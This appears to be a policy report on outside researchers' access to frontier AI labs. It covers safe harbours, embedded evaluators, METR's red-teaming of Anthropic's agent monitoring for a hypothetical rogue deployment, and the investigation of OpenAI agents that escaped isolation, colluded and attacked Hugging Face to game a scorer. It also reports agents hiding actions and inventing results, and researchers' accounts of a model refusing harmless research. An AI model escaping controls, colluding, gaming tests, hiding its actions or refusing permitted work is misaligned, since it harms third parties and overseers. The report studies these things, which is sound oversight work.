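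Under Anthropic's enforcement rules, researchers who test safeguards could lose access to its models. The company acts when an organization's prompts break the usage policy more often than a set threshold. A customer with a harmless business will rarely reach it, but a researcher testing safeguards may send almost nothing but forbidden requests, so thorough testing can look like serious abuse. Anthropic also recommends that a research programme with many members share one account. If one member's tests cross the threshold, colleagues could lose access too, even if their work has nothing to do with safety.

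Researchers can be deterred without being banned. According to Longpre and colleagues, many wait to see what happens to the first team that tries something, then copy its limits. Some choose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more revealing. Others tell only a few close contacts what they have found, so nobody else can check it. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. They explain how deterrence works but don't measure how much research it has prevented.

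The legal threat is harder to assess. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) identifies two American laws that companies could use against researchers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical locks. Security researchers have faced action under the first and obtained an exemption from the second because it was hampering their work. In the nearest AI example, OpenAI responded to a copyright lawsuit from the *New York Times* by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, so this doesn't show that the company would sue an academic, but a university's lawyers might still advise against taking the risk.

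Some researchers do go ahead and have found faults. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses in less widely used languages, attacks that rely on persuasion, and ways to remove a model's safeguards undetected through the developer's own fine-tuning service. One reason to welcome this research is that it helps developers learn of such faults before criminals exploit them.

### The safe-harbour proposal

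In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues published their proposed remedy along with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. They asked developers for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under the second, it would protect vetted researchers from losing their accounts or having their use restricted.

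A legal safe harbour needs no prior approval, because a court can judge afterwards whether someone acted in good faith. An attacker gains little from it, since it doesn't cover illegal acts. A technical safe harbour has to work during the tests, when the developer sees only forbidden requests and can't be sure who is sending them. For the technical safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers receive protected accounts. Alternatively, developers could offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend.

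Universities could play a modest role in joint oversight by authorizing researchers' accounts, which requires no access to weights or secrets. They already review experiments on people, and could check a researcher's identity and plans more easily than a company that receives thousands of applications. Having universities authorize accounts would also reduce favouritism. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to enter its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back.

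The researchers reviewed seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney) and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Several promised not to pursue people who reported conventional security faults, such as a way into someone else's account, but those promises did not cover testing whether a model would help a user build a cyberweapon. Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the researcher depends on the judgement of the company whose product is at fault.

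Three companies went further. Klyman and colleagues report that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft of the paper, extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Cohere permitted deliberate attacks on its API if researchers responsibly disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic began to pay for new jailbreaks that work across many requests in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Such a scheme would not benefit researchers who study political bias or advice on self-harm.

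The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their research programmes in 2026 still fall short of a technical safe harbour. OpenAI tells researchers who think it banned them for their work that its usage policies still apply and they can appeal through its help centre. Anthropic states that participants receive no exemption, but it will consider one for researchers who already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, if that employee starts an internal approval process. It directs others who study jailbreaks to its reward scheme. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of personal connection that Longpre and colleagues complained about two years earlier. By late 2026 several companies had adopted parts of the safe harbour proposal, but no major developer appears to have adopted all of it.

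Klyman and colleagues want governments to require safe harbours if companies will not adopt them voluntarily. Requiring legal protection seems reasonable, because it burdens an honest developer very little. A law on protected accounts would be harder to write, because it would have to specify who vets the researchers and what happens when one of them misuses an account.

### Reporting what researchers find

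A protected researcher must still decide whom to tell about a fault. In software security, researchers generally warn the maker privately, give it time to fix the fault, and then publish. AI researchers had no settled equivalent in 2024. They disagreed about whether to notify companies before publication and whether to release the prompts that caused a failure, and some companies were more likely to reply than others.

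*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting faults in AI models. Researchers would submit standardized reports and follow agreed rules of engagement, making it easier for companies to reproduce and rank the faults. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of fault, not only security bugs, and include a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models and telling only one company leaves the others exposed.

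A programmer can often repair a software bug with a few lines of code, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a bad behaviour, and even then may not remove it completely. If researchers must stay silent until the fault is gone, they may have to wait indefinitely. A reporting system therefore needs a deadline after which they can publish at least a general description of the fault. Without one, a developer could use the reporting process to suppress findings that its terms of service no longer prevent.

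### Late models and safeguards that block research

Credits and a safe harbour don't help researchers study a model they can't use. In 2026, safety researchers outside the companies complained of a widening gap between the models they could use and those available to the developers' own staff. They had previously been able to use the best public model for the few weeks before a better one came out. But in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public while initially restricting Mythos 5 to a programme for defending important software against cyberattacks. Anthropic chose partners for that programme according to how much damage an attack on their code could do, so a university safety group would not qualify, however good its own security.

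The harm from a delay depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months. Outsiders who receive models three months late can then hand over tasks only about 59% as long as insiders can (2^(−3/4) ≈ 0.59), and those who receive them six months late only about 35% as long. This is a growing handicap for people who use models to speed up their own research, and it means that people who examine models find faults later.

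Some researchers reported that safeguards made Fable 5 refuse to help with harmless work on training methods or unusual model designs, even when the models being studied were tiny. Others said that its cybersecurity filters interrupted research on controlling untrusted AI systems. These accounts are anecdotal, and at least one researcher doing similar work met no refusals. Still, they suggest that filters can block safety research by mistake, because studying an attack involves many of the same questions as preparing one.

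A test of what the public can get from a model should keep every filter in place, but testing the model's full abilities requires removing the filters, which academics with ordinary accounts can't arrange. METR has said that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these filters for its tests before release. A professor who tried to repeat METR's measurements on the released model might therefore get lower scores.

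Developers reply that looser access would help people who want to do harm. Anthropic says its limits balance supporting research with keeping its systems safe, and that it couldn't otherwise sustain a free programme with so many applicants. The misuse argument is strong for unfiltered models, since a working recipe for a weapon is equally dangerous whoever asked for it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a legal safe harbour, which gives testers no new abilities. It also doesn't rule out vetting. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organizations apply for reduced cybersecurity safeguards, so they evidently trust some outsiders, but neither is known to have an equivalent for the safeguards on AI research.

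### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers who can't get deeper access to a closed model often study an open-weight one, whose weights the developer has published. They can inspect its activations, fine-tune it and switch off its safeguards without asking permission or risking a suspended account. The model also stays the same, whereas a developer can alter or withdraw a model behind an API before anyone has repeated an experiment. Even Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship for new safety researchers that they will mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs.

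Companies differ in how close their released models are to the frontier. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only those of less advanced models, Gemma 3 and Grok-1. The institute's only example of deep access at Anthropic was one Redwood Research researcher who had received employee-like access. Academics therefore depend on a few companies' decisions to keep publishing weights, and have no say in those decisions.

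According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use, because faults there do immediate harm, but rigorous work requires access to a model's internals, which those systems rarely allow. Some findings carry over from open models to closed ones, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed, but others may not, because models trained differently can fail in different ways. A researcher who finds that a probe detects deception in an open model has a good reason to try it on a closed one, but can't assume that it will work there.

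The largest open models still require expensive hardware, so academics may have to settle for smaller versions that behave differently. Publishing weights also gives attackers the same freedom as researchers, and International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give this as their reason for keeping theirs closed. Outsiders can't learn from an open model how another company runs its closed one.

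## The first outside investigations inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has twice sent staff into an AI company to examine how it runs its closed models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the company's oversight of its own AI agents. In July and August, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI trying to explain an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company.

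### Three weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic runs AI agents inside the company and uses automated monitors to check records of the agents' actions. David Rein of METR examined part of this monitoring and the security around it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he was asked to imagine himself as an evil version of Claude and work out how to start a "rogue deployment" (a copy of a model running outside the company's control) without getting caught.

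METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and that its staff answered his questions throughout. METR listed nothing that Anthropic had refused to show him, but Anthropic may have refused requests that METR didn't list.

Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses and concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks but would miss others. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses, one within a day. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

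He also tested whether Anthropic's agents were clever enough to exploit such weaknesses. He gave them 32 ideas for getting round the company's controls, half of which a human had judged good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best agent got 19 right (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A human researcher who works on monitoring scored about 90% on 12 of the ideas.

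Much of the reassurance therefore came from the models' limitations. Rein wrote that a good deal of his confidence depended on the models having little information about how the monitoring worked, but a later model might have more. Charnock and colleagues also point out that METR's account of the visit doesn't mention any test of whether staff review alerts properly and in time.

Few people could check Rein's work. His 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. The public got a three-paragraph statement in March and longer extracts in May. METR didn't explain who decided what to redact. Anthropic's chief executive later promised a standing arrangement for embedded evaluators, which suggests the company found the experience acceptable.

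### A comparison of four companies

The extracts appeared in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR describes as the first industry-wide assessment of the risk that companies' internal agents pursue goals nobody gave them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* covers the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

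Those 44 cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but they don't measure how common it is, because the total depends on what the companies noticed and what METR could see. By comparing the companies, METR also observed that some developers track their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others, which no single company could have discovered from its own records.

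In a programme recorded on 15 May, Wiblin (2026) took some comfort from Rein's finding that models were still very bad at key steps and so couldn't yet do meaningful damage. METR planned a second round of tests within months. By then a newer model at OpenAI had done a good deal of damage in a July attack. Rein had tested different models at a different company, so the attack doesn't refute those results, but it shows how quickly a reassuring assessment can go out of date.

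### What METR wanted after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness. Agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day.

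On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. As The Decoder describes it, companies would log the incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the inquiries into the most serious ones or review them in depth. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a stage of training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's remedies would deal with it. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

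A day later METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow assessment, which OpenAI (2026) announced. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which fell well short of the proposal.

| What METR proposed in July | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that supplied about 95% |
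| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

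### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood sought to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

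OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the agents' earlier unauthorized communication during training, which went back to May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's internal inquiry or its planned remedies.

The investigators at first had two days. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had improvised. When the investigators asked for more, they got about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full board arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions,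 partly because they didn't know what was missing.

On their second visit, the investigators estimated how much was missing. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could match only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited them back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler search. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

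They then drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. The remaining message had no known author. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from agents outside the collection is just under 5%, so METR's claim to have identified who wrote well over 95% of the activity is a little too strong if it rests on this sample alone.

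The investigators could measure the gap because they could check the first set of records against a second set from the message board. This method can't detect material missing from both sets, and OpenAI supplied both. But it let the investigators quantify a vague concern about selection, producing a figure that the company could confirm and then improve.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for that. Most press accounts had said that the agents broke in to steal answers.

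Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The investigators searched the transcripts for any agent that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

They also blamed the test. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

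OpenAI described the motive somewhat differently, naming the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because a company that thinks its agents wanted the answers might hide the answers better, which wouldn't stop agents that already have them.

### The missing model and the unreliable readers

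The investigators couldn't query the internal model that drove the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant no outsider could test whether the model would do the same again, or something worse. The investigators also couldn't look directly at data in OpenAI's infrastructure, and had to ask for each dataset and rely on OpenAI to extract it.

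Even so, the investigators had far more material than they could read, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a plainly malicious act by one of the attacking agents without making clear that it was malicious.

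GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but couldn't rule this out. METR also suspected that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, though those METR found were small and obvious tests. The investigators ran 12 automated searches over the transcripts but had little time to read the results of three.

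These problems affect some findings more than others. The broad outline is fairly secure because it matches OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's record of when the attack ended. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI classifier. The stories about individual agents are even less certain, since GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarized many of them and the investigators couldn't always check them against the full transcript.

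### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private draft quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim passages in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. It reviewed drafts four times and commented on their structure, emphasis and tone as well as their accuracy.

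METR therefore did not have a full right to publish. As a partial substitute, it could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text disclosing the removal. METR stated that OpenAI had not. Readers can't verify this, but they would have known if METR had thought otherwise.

METR took no money from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth. Its dependence on future access is probably a more serious conflict of interest. METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and knew its report could discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It admitted that this had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission suggests that an evaluator can feel pressure to go easy on a developer even after refusing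 its money.

METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Theirs ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, and OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, contains almost nothing in the models' own words. OpenAI did quote some of the models' reasoning in the accompanying blog post.

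METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and wanted the law to require this if companies refused. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI gave outsiders more access than any developer is known to have given after an incident, but could have withdrawn it at any point.

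### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed message board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

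It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the outside investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the assessment informed its analysis, but OpenAI's staff and the security company CrowdStrike also worked on the incident. METR and Redwood didn't see the report before publication and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's remedies. When OpenAI announced its new rules, readers had only the company's own claim that they worked.

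### What a test of the finished model would have missed

A pre-release test would not have covered the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Such a test could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack began to develop. But the incident grew out of more than a thousand agents sharing OpenAI's systems and learning from each other, which an evaluator testing one model through an API would not see.

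The released product also behaves differently from the underlying model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An outsider who tested only the product could easily have concluded that there was little to worry about.

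At Anthropic, Rein examined the company's monitoring, which is separate from the model. He thought many of the weaknesses were easy to guess, but many others were "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

The investigators may not have needed to be physically present. At OpenAI they worked mostly with files, which the company could have sent them, and they did much of the writing elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues accept that remote evaluators can also request data and interview staff. Being on site did make it easier to ask researchers how they had put the data together. It probably also made OpenAI more willing to show raw chains of thought, which it treats as a trade secret.

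### What university groups could have done

One person did the work at Anthropic in three weeks, so a university team would have been large enough. An academic who studies how to control untrusted AI systems could have done it, given the same access to the monitoring as an employee, vetting by the company and three weeks away from teaching. Getting invited is harder. Both companies chose to work with an organization they already knew, and METR advertises for more developers to partner with.

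Much of the work at OpenAI called for skills that are common in universities. Statisticians could have designed the sampling of messages, people who study networks could have mapped who worked with whom, and researchers who study industrial accidents could have interviewed staff. A university could also have addressed the investigation's biggest weakness by measuring how often the AI readers were wrong. Two people reading the same 300 excerpts, at ten minutes per excerpt, would need 100 hours between them to produce an error rate for the classifiers behind the main figures. Ten minutes may be too little, because METR found that excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context.

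Computing would have been a serious obstacle for a university. The $400,000 in credits is 400 times the largest grant in OpenAI's programme for outside researchers, and OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Speed would have been another obstacle, since METR reached agreement with OpenAI and its team began work that evening. Few universities could arrange a contract, vetted staff and people free to travel in a day, so they would need all of these in place before an incident happened.

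Universities are better placed to study causes, work that METR expects to take longer and that OpenAI left out of the investigation. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorized communication resulted from training them to work together. Academics could test this by training open-weight models with and without collaborative tasks and comparing how they behave when they are supposed to work alone. They would need a fair amount of computing power and a description of OpenAI's training tasks. A positive result would make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but would not prove that it was true of OpenAI's model.

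Some evidence doesn't depend on the developer. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, with code and records from its systems, so a university could work with the victim of an attack even if the company responsible refused to cooperate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called for a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Full publication would give attackers a lot of useful material, so controlled access for vetted researchers seems wiser. Such access would also let a second team check METR's findings, which nobody outside OpenAI can do while the company keeps the transcripts.

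## The terms Anthropic and OpenAI set for embedded evaluators

METR's early visits to Anthropic and OpenAI lasted days or weeks. In September 2026, the two companies' chief executives promised outside evaluators longer stays. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September urging developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged later that day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

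The phrase doesn't specify what evaluators can see or publish. An accountant and a safety researcher at the same company have access to very different information, and neither is normally free to publish it. The value of both pledges therefore depended on the contracts that followed.

### What evaluators asked for

Before either company had announced terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September. The forum also promotes a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. The letter sets five conditions:

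1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Developers should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
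4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The fifth condition is much more precise than "employee-like" because it names the kind of employee. The third allows more redaction than it first appears to, because almost everything about how a company trains a model is intellectual property. A developer could follow it and still remove most of the evidence behind a finding.

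Some of the signatories stood to work under whatever terms the companies accepted, which gave them a stake in the outcome but also meant they knew where earlier arrangements had fallen short. They included staff from METR and SecureBio and the chief executive of Transluce, a research laboratory that tests AI models and later signed an agreement with OpenAI.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

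Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

Anthropic says it makes the last exception because evaluators may also work for its rivals. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. An evaluator might need them to assess chain-of-thought monitoring, for example. If a design let a model reason at length without writing anything down, the model's chain of thought would be less useful for monitoring, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design could overestimate how well the monitoring works.

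METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the passage's contents. Readers of METR's extracts from the March visit, by contrast, never learned who had decided on the redactions.

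Clubic reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the six embedded evaluators. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the colleagues best qualified to catch the team's mistakes will see little more than the public does.

Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates in a separate report on how fast the company was improving its models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The report, published on 5 November, was based on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the difference.

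Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had more reason than usual to care about what a report revealed. McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so its redactions may not be typical of what the six will face.

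### Anthropic's other evaluators

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and most of its other partnerships are at an early stage.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
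| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a trial review of the previous report. Once SecureBio finishes, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period makes sense before a company shares dangerous or valuable information. The trial also gives a first-tier evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because Anthropic alone decides who moves up.

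Faculty, the AI business of the consulting group Accenture, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic has described Faculty's position less clearly than SecureBio's, but said that all its partners except METR have more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four agreements

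OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, after signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House AI accord it had signed in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

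| Evaluator | Task | Access | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two public reports, after redaction |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment would test its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, after redaction |
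| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of trained models | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Public findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Of the four agreements, only Apollo's is known to have a fixed length. Apollo's six evaluators will examine four claims about subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it.

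METR's first assessment covers one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run. This is a sensible place to look, because OpenAI's agents began their unauthorized communication during training, long before the attack on Hugging Face. But METR had asked for more. In October it proposed that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

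According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's assignment is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests and ways to improve them. A team could do much of this without an employee's access, and Transluce says its pilot isn't comparable to employee-level access.

Goodfire may get the deepest technical access of the four, since its researchers will analyse the models' internals during training. That would be considerably more access than outsiders had at the start of the year. However, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Under the California report's definitions, Goodfire would be a second-party evaluator. It would be a useful one, but the public would learn only what Goodfire and OpenAI chose to publish.

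The November terms improve on OpenAI's earlier ones by letting Apollo tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. Under the earlier terms, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

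### What evaluators can learn from employees

Apollo's team can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorized. Apollo can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Formal conversations go on record.

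Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had read the monitoring alerts for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could check the records of who opened each alert. But its access covers only agreed models and periods, which might not include that week. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant to monitoring. Readers would know that a question remained open, but not that anyone had missed an alert.

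There is a good argument for some rule of this kind, because employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and an evaluator should check what they say before publishing it. But under OpenAI's rule, the company being evaluated does some of the checking. A rule requiring Apollo to find a second source or give OpenAI a chance to reply would guard against most errors without giving OpenAI that role.

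OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for caution. California sued the company the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Anything an employee told an evaluator about past failures might be useful to the state's lawyers.

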